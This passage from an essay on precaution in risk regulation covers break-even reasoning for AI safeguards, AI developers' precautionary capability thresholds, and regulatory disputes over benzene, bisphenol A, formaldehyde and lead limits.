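where p is the probability that the harm happens without them, L is the loss they would prevent and C is their cost. The cost includes the good work that safeguards get in the way of. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warns that its safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse, and slow or stop even tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

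If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, they break even when the probability of that loss is 1 per cent. A developer can therefore believe that its model is almost certainly harmless and still have good reason to add safeguards.

For a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability falls to one in 100,000. No trial can measure a probability that small, so the developer has to rely on its risk model and expert judgement. Critics can always say that it has not shown the danger to be real.

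Experts may also disagree a hundredfold about the probability, with one group putting it at 0.05 per cent and another at 5 per cent. With a loss of $1 billion, the break-even point of 1 per cent lies between the two estimates, so the two groups would make different decisions. A developer that finds both groups equally credible should use the ordinary average, about 2.5 per cent, and add the safeguards. It should add them even if it gives the more worried group only a 20 per cent chance of being right. With a loss of $1 trillion, both estimates are far above the break-even point, so the two groups should agree to add the safeguards even though they disagree about the probability.

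Safeguards that prevent only part of the harm have to clear a higher bar. If they stop a fraction e of it, the rule becomes

p > C ÷ (e × L)

In the $1 billion example, safeguards that stop half the harm are worth adding if the probability of harm is above 2 per cent, while those that stop a tenth are worth adding only if it is above 10 per cent. If the loss would be $1 trillion, safeguards that stop just a tenth of it are worth $10 million even when the probability is one in 10,000.

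But safeguards can be worth their cost and still leave too much risk. Suppose a model would bring $500 million in benefits, and safeguards costing $10 million would stop 80 per cent of the harm. If the chance of a $1 trillion loss without safeguards is 0.1 per cent, the safeguards cut the expected loss from $1 billion to $200 million, and releasing the model with them is better than withholding it. If the chance is 1 per cent, they cut the expected loss from $10 billion to $2 billion, which still exceeds the benefits, so the developer should withhold the model.

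The result also depends on whose losses count. A company pays for its own safeguards, while most of the damage from a pandemic would fall on other people. If the company counted only the $10 billion it might lose in a $1 trillion disaster, its break-even probability would be a hundred times too high. This is a reason for someone outside the company to set L, or at least to see the figure the company used.

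### When another study is worth the wait

A developer that can't settle the probability may prefer to wait for better evidence. The case for waiting depends on what happens in the meantime and on whether any result would change the developer's decision.

Suppose the model will be in use for two years. Safeguards cost $10 million a year and prevent all the harm. The chance of a $1 billion loss is either 0.05 per cent or 5 per cent a year, and the developer thinks the two equally likely. A $2 million study would show after six months which figure is right.

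| What the developer does | Expected cost over two years |
|---|---|
| No safeguards and no study | $50.5 million |
| Safeguards for two years and no study | $20 million |
| Study, with no safeguards until the result | $22.5 million |
| Study, with safeguards until the result | $14.9 million |

The study is worth doing, but only if the developer adds the safeguards while waiting for the results. Leaving the model without safeguards for six months would be worse than keeping them on for the full two years and never doing the study.

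If the developer gave the higher estimate only a 10 per cent chance of being right, the average probability would be about 0.5 per cent a year, below the break-even point. Its best option would then be to run the study without safeguards, at an expected cost of $6.9 million, compared with $9.2 million if it added them during the study. The developer should therefore use the present evidence to decide whether to have safeguards during the study, and then use the results to decide whether to have them afterwards.

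A study with low statistical power may not help the developer decide. Suppose the higher estimate is right only if the model doubles novices' odds of success. A trial with as little power as Active Site's would miss that effect 64 per cent of the time, so a null result should lower the developer's confidence in the higher estimate only from 50 to about 40 per cent. The average probability would still be about 2 per cent, and the developer would keep the safeguards whatever the trial found. A null result from a trial with 90 per cent power would cut that confidence to about 10 per cent, which is low enough for the developer to remove the safeguards.

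All of this assumes the developer can change its safeguards later, so a company that plans to publish a model's weights has to finish the study first or accept the risk. For models on its own servers, a company can limit access in the meantime. Hindustan Times suggests keeping a model "under lock and key" after a significant jump in biological capability, until researchers know how much it helps. That is sensible when the study is quick. If it takes a year, the model may be out of date before the result arrives, and the benefits lost in that year count against waiting.

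### The American limit on benzene

American regulators tried to cut the workplace limit for benzene, a solvent and an ingredient of petrol, without estimating the risk, and the Supreme Court stopped them. Doctors published the first case of leukaemia linked to benzene in 1928, but Infante's *Benzene* reports that no one followed a group of exposed workers to measure the risk until the 1970s. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took its limit from an existing industrial standard: 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over the working day.

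Peter Infante and his colleagues reported in 1977 that leukaemia was at least five times as common as expected among workers who had made a rubber food wrap at two Ohio factories. They also wrongly suggested that exposures there were generally between zero and 15 ppm, which made the result look like evidence of harm close to the limit.

OSHA had a general policy for substances that cause cancer. Unless someone clearly proved that a safe level existed, it assumed there was none (the no-threshold assumption) and set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. It therefore invited comments only on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. In February 1978 it issued a limit of 1 ppm.

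OSHA estimated that reducing the exposure of 35,000 workers would require employers to invest about $266 million, spend roughly $200 million more in the first year, and then spend $34 million a year. An industry witness calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected that calculation. It said it had to choose the most protective level because no level was safe and nobody could quantify the benefits precisely.

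The witness's figure of two deaths among 30,000 people in six years can seem small or large depending on how it is presented. If the new limit prevented all of those deaths, the yearly spending alone would come to about $100 million per death. The same figure also implies a risk of one in 2,000 over a 45-year working life. If the true risk were ten times the industry's figure, it would be one in 200, and each death prevented would cost about $10 million. OSHA could have argued from numbers like these but chose not to.

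### What the Supreme Court asked for

In July 1980 five of the nine justices voted against the rule, though not all for the same reasons. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of risk. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that the change would reduce it.

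Stevens put the burden of proof on the agency, which had to show that significant harm at 10 ppm was more likely than not. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. In the same passage he wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance significant for someone who regularly breathes petrol vapour. The industry's own estimate for benzene was half the second figure, averaged over workers whose exposure was often well below 10 ppm.

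Stevens still allowed OSHA to act without scientific certainty and to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. The agency didn't have to calculate an exact probability or wait for deaths. He also suggested that it could require monitoring and medical tests below the limit, then lower the limit if the results showed it was too high.

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) announced a limit of 1 ppm, the same as in 1978, with a higher limit of 5 ppm for short exposures. This time OSHA had a numerical risk assessment, which predicted about ten extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers over a lifetime at 1 ppm. If risk is proportional to exposure, that would mean about 100 per 1,000 at the previous limit of 10 ppm. OSHA confirmed in a later notice on benzene that it had found a significant risk in 1987.

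Data on the factory workers had also improved. *Benzene and leukemia*, a follow-up study, compared leukaemia deaths with the number expected in the general population. Workers with the lowest total exposure, equivalent to less than 1 ppm for 40 years, had 1.09 times the expected number. Workers whose total was equivalent to 10 ppm or more for 40 years had 66 times the expected number. Career-long exposure at the old limit was clearly dangerous. The risk at 1 ppm was still too small to see in these workers, so anyone estimating it had to extend a curve from higher doses.

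### The price of the delay

OSHA took about ten years to get from its first attempt at a 1 ppm limit on benzene to a limit that lasted. Infante and a colleague estimated that the extra exposure during the delay would eventually cause 198 deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, another blood cancer. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* gives between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths from exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987. The range is wide because so little was known about the risk per unit of dose, but even its lower end means the delay caused 30 deaths.

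OSHA took seven years to replace the rule after the court's decision, and it might have saved some of that time by estimating the risk in 1978. Infante thinks the problem is the demand for numbers, because the agency now has to answer every speculative theory of how a substance causes cancer before it can propose a limit. Mirer (2016), in *More Lessons from Early Warnings*, objects that a quantitative test makes it easier for people to accept one death, then two, then a hundred. The 1987 benzene limit gives his objection some support. OSHA has since treated one extra death per 1,000 workers as significant, yet by its own estimate the limit allowed ten. It set the limit at 1 ppm because it judged that industry could not feasibly go lower.

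An AI developer or regulator should publish even a poor numerical estimate, because others can correct it but can do little with a claim that no level is safe. Finding that the risk is significant isn't enough to set the limit, which also depends on what safeguards can achieve and what they cost.

### The European Commission's version of precaution

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives authorities more room to act before they know the size of the risk. They may take protective measures without waiting for proof when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but can't determine the risk with enough certainty.

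Under the Commission's conditions, measures should be proportionate to the level of protection that society has chosen and consistent with measures in similar cases. Authorities should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review their measures as the science develops. The Commission warns against aiming for zero risk and accepts that the right response may be to fund research or do nothing. It adds that deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political decision.

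Even under the precautionary principle, European consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary. The main exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives, which companies must show to be safe before selling them. Authorities can also shift the burden to the producer for other products, but only case by case.

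Stevens and the Commission agree on more than their reputations suggest. Both reject zero risk as a goal and allow cautious assumptions. OSHA's 1978 rule might have fallen short of the Commission's guidelines too, because the agency had declined to estimate the rule's benefits. They differ over what an agency may do when an honest estimate is still very uncertain. Stevens would require an agency that can't show that a significant risk is more likely than not to leave the limit unchanged. The Commission would let it act on reasonable concern, as long as it keeps looking for better evidence.

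For a rare catastrophe, the Commission's approach fits the break-even rule better. A regulator that waits until harm is more likely than not is using a break-even probability of 50 per cent, which makes sense only if safeguards cost half as much as the disaster. Stevens avoided part of this problem by asking whether a significant risk was likely, rather than whether harm was likely. A one in a thousand risk of death could count as significant, so the agency had to be fairly sure only that the risk was about that large. For AI, regulators often can't meet even that standard, because experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100 or more.

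### Safeguards without a finding

The frontier AI rules in California, New York and the EU have no approval step like the one for medicines, so developers have largely set their own burden of proof. Since 2025 several have used precautionary activation, which means applying a threshold's safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed it, even though they had not found that it had.

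| Model | Date | What the company concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | It had not determined whether the model needed the next level of safeguards for chemical and biological weapons | Released it with them |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm | Treated it as High and added safeguards |
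| GPT-5 | August 2025 | The same | The same, for the version that reasons at length |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | The model met the Critical threshold | Required stronger safeguards in development and before release |

Claude Opus 4 was the first of these models. When Anthropic announced the decision, it said its policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic therefore took the precaution partly because of a rule it had already set for itself. The new safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, make the model harder to misuse for weapons and its weights harder to steal.

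Anthropic had also started building the safeguards early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but that Anthropic expected a later one might. By May 2025 it could add them without delaying the release for long, which lowered the cost side of the break-even rule. When Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025, Google similarly sped up its work on safeguards because it thought a later version might reach the capability threshold within months.

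OpenAI used almost the same wording in its system cards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. It acknowledged that it did not have definitive evidence that either model met its definition of High biological capability, and described its decision as precautionary.

Active Site's later result does not mean the 2025 decisions were mistakes. The companies had to act on what they knew at the time, and the trial could not rule out smaller effects that would have justified fairly cheap safeguards against a pandemic.

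### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

The Astra case concerned a higher threshold and placed a greater burden on the developer. OpenAI's framework requires it to reduce the risks of a High model before release, and those of a Critical model during development as well. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

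On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did.

OpenAI thus tightened its controls first and kept testing, which is the option with the smallest loss in the table of waiting strategies. If it had waited for a firm finding, staff would have worked with a Critical model under weaker security for another 25 days. But a single case can't show how often such suspicions prove right. Evidence also comes faster for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because a company can test a model's hacking on computers within weeks.

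"Cannot rule out" is also a vague standard. A company could use it when it sees a 30 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold, or a 1 per cent chance. The standard would be easier to check if the company stated the probability at which it would act and the evidence that would bring its estimate below that level. Otherwise the company could act on a small doubt about one model and dismiss a larger doubt about the next.

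In all of these cases the company that built the model also judged the evidence. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough", and points out that regulators of food and medicines don't let manufacturers judge their own products. The paper calls for governments, universities and civil society groups to help set the thresholds as well as check them. Independent judges would be especially useful when a company decides not to act on a doubt. Companies announce precautionary activations, but they have much less reason to publicise doubts they dismissed.

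### Where precaution should stop

Critics of precaution argue that it has no natural stopping point. Stevens objected that OSHA's policy would have let the agency impose enormous costs for little benefit, because it could regulate any of the thousands of workplace substances known or suspected to cause cancer, however small the exposure. OSHA itself stopped short of what its policy implied. It set the same 1 ppm limit everywhere, although some unions thought parts of industry could go well below that, and it required no monitoring below 0.5 ppm because the benefit would not justify the cost.

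AI developers face a similar problem, because nobody can prove that a capable model is harmless. A company that added safeguards whenever it could imagine a disaster would restrict every model, including those that help researchers develop vaccines and engineers repair software.

The break-even rule works as a stopping point when the loss is moderate. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, a developer should stop paying for them once the probability of that loss falls below 1 per cent. When the loss is very large, the rule alone isn't enough. If someone claims that a model could cause $1,000 trillion in damage, the same safeguards would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 100 million, which people can't reliably tell from zero.

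A developer can limit such arguments in two ways. The first is to require a specific account of how the harm would happen and evidence that the model helps with at least one difficult step. The Commission's guidelines similarly require authorities to identify a potentially dangerous effect before invoking precaution. The second is to count the disasters that the developer's safeguards might make more likely. Suppose a filter cuts the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by 0.01 percentage points, but slows vaccine research enough to raise the chance of an equally bad natural one by the same amount. The filter then does not reduce the overall risk, and the resources spent on it are wasted. Exempting verified vaccine researchers would keep most of the filter's benefit.

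### When a demand for evidence delays the evidence

The opposite objection is that demanding strong evidence before acting rewards people for not looking for it. Benzene had killed workers for decades before anyone measured its leukaemia risk in a large group. Infante notes that the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, concluded in 1948 that the only absolutely safe exposure was zero, but then recommended a limit of 50 ppm or less.

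Researchers had a similar debate about AI in 2025. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accepted that evidence is essential to good policy, but argued that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They compared some calls for more evidence to how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation. They argued that governments should first adopt rules that produce evidence, and listed 15 goals for such rules.

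In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* that summer, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on grounding policy in scientific evidence, but they also wanted policy to generate evidence. Their proposals included encouraging companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harms after release, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

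The two papers agree on much of what governments should do first, but neither settles how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts a model. The break-even rule suggests that the standard should depend on how burdensome the measure is. A duty to test models and report the results imposes little burden, so a small chance of serious harm is enough to justify it. Withholding a model from everyone can be far more burdensome, so justifying it requires either a higher probability of harm or a much larger potential loss.

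Casper and his colleagues are right that a government should not require proof of harm before it requires companies to look for it, because the companies best placed to find the evidence would then have the least reason to collect it. The case for a higher standard of proof is stronger when a measure is costly and hard to reverse. A mistaken restriction also does harm, and people who never received a treatment or a software repair may not know what they lost. Stevens's suggestion of monitoring below the limit addresses both concerns. An AI regulator could leave models below the threshold on the market but require their developers to record attempted misuse and run uplift trials, so that it would have more evidence for its next decision.

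## Handling authorities that read the same studies differently

More evidence does not always end a dispute, because expert bodies can set very different limits after reading the same studies. Since 2006, European agencies have adopted limits for bisphenol A that differ by a factor of 250,000 (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024, *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*). In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a cancer estimate for formaldehyde in 2024 and proposed to drop it a year later.

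### How EFSA reached 0.2 nanograms

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics and in the linings of food cans, and small amounts pass into food. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, sets a tolerable daily intake for such substances, the amount a person can consume daily for life without appreciable harm. In 2015 it provisionally set this at 4 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight. In April 2023 it cut the limit to 0.2 nanograms (0.0002 µg) per kilogram, a 20,000-fold drop.

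*Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023) explains the EFSA panel's calculation, which starts from a 2016 study by Luo and colleagues. Luo's team gave pregnant and nursing mice BPA in their drinking water, then counted Th17 cells, which take part in inflammation, in the offspring's spleens. In female offspring, the share of these cells rose from about 1.2 per cent without added BPA to 2.1 per cent at the middle dose and 3.2 per cent at the highest.

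EFSA started from the benchmark dose for a 40 per cent rise in this share, using the lower end of its range, 0.53 µg/kg a day. It estimated that a person needs only 0.0155 times a mouse's dose to get the same exposure in the blood. It then divided by an uncertainty factor of 50:

0.53 µg × 0.0155 = 0.0082 µg, or 8.2 ng

8.2 ng ÷ (2.5 × 10 × 2) = 0.16 ng, which EFSA rounded to 0.2 ng

The factor of 2.5 allows for people being more sensitive than mice to the same amount in the blood, and the factor of 10 allows for differences between people. The panel added the factor of 2 because its experts, on average, put the chance that the lowest harmful dose was below 8.2 ng at 57 to 73 per cent.

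In its 2021 draft, EFSA proposed a limit of 0.04 ng, a fifth of the final figure. The draft used the same mouse study but converted the mouse dose to 0.93 ng for people, about a ninth of the equivalent dose in the final version.

### Where the German institute differs

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) proposed a limit of 200 ng in 2023, a thousand times EFSA's. The table draws on a comparison by the Committee on Toxicity, a group of experts who advise the British government, in its *Supplementary statement to the COT’s position paper on bisphenol A (BPA)* (2026).

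| | EFSA, 2015 | EFSA, 2023 | BfR, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Change in kidney weight in mice | More Th17 cells in young mice | Lower sperm counts in adult rats |
| Starting dose in animals, per kg per day | 8,960 µg | 0.53 µg | 26 µg in one study, 50 µg in another |
| Conversion to a human dose | × 0.068 | × 0.0155 | × 0.2 to 1.55 |
| Allowance for uncertainty | ÷ 150 | ÷ 50 | A statistical distribution for each unknown |
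| Limit per kg per day | 4 µg | 0.2 ng | 200 ng |

BfR's method gave a range of possible limits for each of two rat studies, from 140 ng to 39 µg for one and from 200 ng to 78 µg for the other. BfR averaged the two lower ends and rounded the result to 200 ng.

The choice of effect explains most of the thousandfold gap. An outsider can check this by changing one step at a time, since both agencies published their steps. If EFSA had kept its mouse study but used BfR's conversion factors, its limit would have been between about 2 and 16 ng. If EFSA had started from BfR's 26 µg and used its own conversion factor for rats, 0.1656, the limit would have been about 86 ng, or somewhat less with an allowance for how short the rat studies were.

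### Is a change in immune cells a harm?

EFSA argues that it can treat the increase in Th17 cells as harmful because these cells are involved in diseases such as psoriasis and asthma. It concedes that nobody has worked out how much disease a given increase leads to. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* replies that the healthy mice showed no inflammation, and that doctors don't know whether extra Th17 cells cause these diseases or merely accompany them.

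The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which regulates medicines that can pick up traces of BPA from their packaging, also disagreed with EFSA. In the agencies' joint report, EMA (2023) accepts that the cells increased in mice, but wants direct evidence that such an increase leads to disease before anyone uses the increase to set a limit. EFSA requires only that the evidence as a whole point to a link.

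The agencies also disagree about which studies to use. EFSA followed a protocol published for comment in advance and, with a few exceptions, considered only studies from 2013 to 2018. This made it harder for the panel to pick studies to suit a conclusion, but it excluded relevant earlier and later work. BfR reviewed more than 600 studies spanning 20 years.

BfR also considers the mouse study too poor to support a limit. The mice lived in cages made of polycarbonate, a plastic that contains BPA, and ate feed that nobody had tested for it, so their true dose is unknown. Leist and colleagues add that the raw data aren't available and that no independent group has confirmed the result. The last point is open to dispute, because the Committee on Toxicity lists four mouse studies with significant immune effects at roughly 5 to 50 µg/kg, and two of them share no authors with the original. These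 studies make the effect in mice more credible but don't show that it harms people.

*European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* defends EFSA, arguing that the evidence clearly supports the cut and welcoming the use of independent academic research on early signs of chronic disease. Standard safety studies often don't look for such signs, so a lack of findings in them is weak evidence that the signs are absent.

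BfR objects that EFSA based its conversion from mice to people on blood measurements from one or two mice over a single hour. Two other studies followed enough animals for 24 hours and gave clearly different results. BfR thinks this choice alone made EFSA's limit 10 to 100 times too low.

BfR has the better case on the size of the limit. EFSA's limit depends on an effect of unknown importance and a conversion based on very few animals, and an error in either could change the limit by more than the uncertainty factor of 50. These weaknesses count against 0.2 ng but don't justify returning to the 2015 limit of 4 µg, which BfR and the Committee on Toxicity both wanted to lower.

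### Why the FDA changed nothing

According to the Committee on Toxicity's account of an unpublished 2024 memo, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered the same two rat studies of sperm counts as BfR did. It weighed them against two others that found no effect on sperm, and judged the second pair methodologically stronger. It therefore kept its earlier conclusion that 5,000 µg/kg a day does not harm rodents.

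BfR's rules made it hard for negative studies to affect its calculation. It excluded studies in which even the highest dose had no effect, because they can't show at what dose an effect would begin. Excluding them makes sense for locating a harmful dose, but only if the effect is real. The Committee on Toxicity called the FDA's review clear and scientifically robust but adopted BfR's limit because it weighed the studies differently than the FDA did.

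### A study designed to bring the two sides together

American government agencies set up a project called CLARITY-BPA to link regulatory and academic research. Its core was a standard two-year study in rats. University researchers ran further tests on animals raised in the same conditions and given the same doses, without knowing which dose each animal had received.

The core study found scattered differences at BPA doses below 25,000 µg/kg a day, but they did not increase with dose or form a consistent pattern. At 25,000 µg/kg, BPA may have affected the females' reproductive organs and the males' pituitary glands. Neither side could blame conflicting results within the project on different housing or doses.

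CLARITY-BPA still did not settle the later dispute. EMA reads it as showing no harm to the immune system at low doses, and BfR notes that the researchers tested for over 530 possible immune effects. EFSA replies that nobody in the project measured Th17 cells in mice. The planners could hardly have foreseen the need to, since the mouse study appeared when the project was already under way. The project is good evidence against obvious immune damage in rats, but it can't show whether the Th17 change in mice matters.

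Leist and colleagues propose repeating the mouse study with higher doses and looking for inflammation. They also want agencies to have the power to commission such a study, because most European regulators can only evaluate research that others have done.

### The same ban with different limits

The European Commission had to act while its advisers disagreed. Food Safety Magazine's *EU Officially Adopts Ban on BPA in All Food Contact Materials* reports that the Commission based the BPA ban on EFSA's assessment. The EU adopted the ban in December 2024 and gave most companies until 20 July 2026 to comply. Some food packaging has a transition period twice as long, according to Ingredients Network's *Bisphenol A packaging ban brings challenges*.

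Britain's food regulator planned a BPA ban from the same date, although its scientific advisers favoured a limit a thousand times higher than EFSA's. Food Packaging Forum's *UK Food Standards Agency postpones ban on bisphenols in FCMs* reports that the agency still intends to ban BPA but won't enforce the ban until Parliament has legislated. The agency delayed it after an industry group warned of economic and environmental damage, not because of the science.

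Exposure estimates help explain how EFSA's and BfR's limits can both support action despite being so different. EFSA estimated from 2008 to 2012 data that adults took in about 100 to 400 ng/kg a day from food and children 200 to 900. Everyone was far above EFSA's new limit, and some people were also above BfR's. Exposure is probably lower now. The FDA's figure of 5,000 µg/kg a day is more than 5,000 times the highest of these estimates, so the FDA saw no reason to act.

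### Formaldehyde and the disappearing cancer estimate

Formaldehyde is a gas that some glues and wood panels give off. In 2024 the EPA concluded from studies of people that breathing it causes myeloid leukaemia and two cancers of the nose and upper throat. The agency assumed that any exposure carries some risk and estimated how much each unit of exposure adds to the chance of cancer.

In December 2025 the agency proposed to stop using that estimate, as Mondaq's *EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* explains, and to rely on a limit for irritation instead. PolicyRisk's *Toxic Update Alert* gives the new starting point as 0.3 parts per million (ppm), with an uncertainty factor of 1. EPA (2025) still accepts that high enough exposure over a long enough period can cause cancer. But it argues that preventing irritation will also prevent cancer, so it doesn't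 need a separate cancer estimate.

The 2024 method estimates an added cancer risk for someone who breathes 0.2 ppm throughout a career, while the proposed method gives no figure. UCSF PRHE, a reproductive and environmental health programme at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that the proposal assumes zero cancer risk below a certain level. California's health-hazard office, OEHHA (2026), wants the EPA to calculate the cancer risk without assuming a threshold.

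Woodworking Network's *EPA releases updated draft risk calculation for Formaldehyde* reports that an industry panel supports the change. The panel argues that the effects depend on concentration, not duration, and that controlled studies of volunteers are more rigorous than observational epidemiology. Controlled studies are more rigorous for irritation, which appears quickly. But no short study of volunteers can detect a cancer that takes years to develop, so these studies don't settle the question of a cancer threshold.

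Formaldehyde would still be regulated under the proposal. EPA's *Revised Draft Unreasonable Risk Determination for Formaldehyde* (2025) still finds an unreasonable risk to health, though the new figures would bring some uses below the agency's level of concern. Public comments closed on 2 February 2026. It is unclear whether EPA has since made a final decision, so the threshold approach is best treated as a proposal.

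### What the procedures settled

EU law requires EFSA and a body that disagrees with it to try to resolve their differences. If they can't, they must publish a joint document that sets out the contested points and the uncertainties in the data. This process sometimes produces agreement. Of the first four disputes in EFSA's *Cases of potential scientific divergence* (2018), the agencies resolved three, and the fourth was an earlier disagreement with a French agency about BPA.

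The joint report on BPA narrowed the dispute between EFSA and EMA. It showed that both agencies accepted the mouse result and might in principle use early biological changes to set limits, but required different evidence that such changes lead to disease. The report doesn't name an experiment that would change either agency's mind or say which standard of proof the Commission should prefer. The process also took time, with public consultation on EFSA's draft closing in February 2022, the agencies meeting in November, and the report following in 2023.

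Outside review can give a government a usable answer without persuading the agencies that disagree. Britain's Committee on Toxicity judged that a full assessment of BPA would take too long, so it compared EFSA's and BfR's work and searched for newer studies. The review gave the country a limit, but EFSA and the FDA did not change their positions.

For formaldehyde, EPA cites a scientific advisory committee that was generally critical of the agency's reliance on draft versions of the 2024 values. Such criticism is a good reason to revise an estimate or widen its range. It doesn't by itself show that a threshold exists, and EPA still has to defend the assumption that one does.

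Disagreement within a committee can be harder to see. EFSA's panel published an average probability of 57 to 73 per cent and noted that individual experts' answers covered a wider range. A reader can't tell from the average whether most experts were near 65 per cent or some were near 30 and others near 95. A minority opinion, in which dissenting members publish their reasons alongside the majority's, would show which assumption they reject, so the next reviewers could examine it first.

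### What AI assessors would need to publish

When a developer, a government institute and an auditor disagree about a model, they could publish a table like the one for BPA. Each would fill in the same rows:

| Step in the BPA dispute | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Which studies count | Every test considered, including abandoned ones, and the rule for leaving any out |
| Animals and doses | The model version, safeguards, tools, token budget, participants and baseline |
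| The effect treated as harm | The result treated as a sign of danger, and the evidence linking it to real attacks |
| Conversion to people | How much of an effect seen in the test would carry over to real attackers |
| Uncertainty factors | A separate figure for each allowance, such as weak elicitation |
| The limit | The trigger, and whether the model reached it |

In this invented example, a developer and an institute assess how much a model helps novices make a weapon. Both use the same trigger, a doubling (a 100 per cent rise) of an attacker's chance of success. Each multiplies three figures to estimate the rise, and the last column replaces the developer's figures with the institute's, one at a time.

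| | Developer | Institute | Developer's result with the institute's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in written plans | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| Share of the improvement that carries over to the laboratory | 25% | 80% | 48% |
| Multiplier for weak elicitation | 1.2 | 2 | 25% |
| Estimated rise in an attacker's chance | 15% | 160% | |

No single change brings the developer's estimate up to the trigger, but the second row has the largest effect. The most useful next study would therefore give novices the written plans and measure how many can carry out a harmless version in a laboratory. Grading more plans would do less to resolve the dispute. Nobody could have worked this out if the two had published only "below the threshold" and "above the threshold".

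The table should also keep the finding separate from the response. Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to similar cyber results in April 2026 because their policies differed, and more testing would not have resolved that.

Some faults in the BPA research have close equivalents in AI trials. People in a control group may secretly use a chatbot, just as control mice can take in BPA from their cages, so researchers should report how they checked for this. They should also keep the raw transcripts so that a second institute can score them confidentially, and the developer should keep the tested version of the model available so that the trial can be repeated.

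Developers and institutes could write a duty like the European one into the agreements that give outside testers access to a model. If they disagreed, they would have to publish a joint account of the disagreement by a fixed deadline. A month would be reasonable for a model awaiting release. The account should name the result that would change each side's mind.

Before a large trial, the two sides could also agree to write down what each would conclude from a large effect, a small one or none. The institute might write that it would still consider the model dangerous after a null result, because it cares about written plans and the trial measures laboratory work. Both sides would then know, before spending $2 million, that the trial could not settle their dispute, and they could add a measure of written plans or choose a different study.

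## Revising a threshold after it has been set

A threshold that experts agree on today may be wrong in two years. New studies may find harm below it, models may become too capable for the test behind it to measure, or better safeguards may make a more capable model acceptable. American regulators have moved limits in both directions for good reasons. They cut the level at which they act on lead in children's blood six times between 1970 and 2021, and in 2000 they took saccharin off their list of carcinogens. AI developers also need to correct bad thresholds, but without loosening one each time a model reaches it.

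### Lead in children's blood

In the 1960s, American health officials treated a child's blood lead as a concern only above 60 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL), close to the levels that cause obvious illness. They lowered the threshold to 40 in 1970, 30 in 1975, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991, as researchers found subtler harm. A child with 20 µg/dL would not have met the official threshold until 1991.

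Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven studies in 2005, covering 1,333 children whom researchers had followed from birth or infancy. They allowed for differences in the mothers' IQ and the children's homes, among other things. The curve that fitted best was logarithmic:

IQ points lost ≈ 2.7 × ln(higher level ÷ lower level)

| Rise in blood lead | IQ points lost | Loss per µg/dL |
|---|---|---|
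| 2.4 to 10 µg/dL | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 µg/dL | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 µg/dL | 1.1 | 0.11 |

Each unit of lead did the most damage at the lowest levels, so the dose-response curve is supralinear. Halving a child's blood lead from 10 to 5 prevents as much IQ loss as halving it from 40 to 20. Other researchers later found errors in the data, but a 2019 correction changed the estimates only slightly and did not change the conclusion.

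The steepness of the curve at low blood lead levels is less certain than the harm. Only about a hundred of the children had never exceeded 7.5 µg/dL. Teresa Bowers and Barbara Beck also argued in 2006 that the statistics alone can produce such a curve, because blood lead is skewed across the population and IQ is not. Even if the relationship were a straight line, 10 µg/dL would still not be safe.

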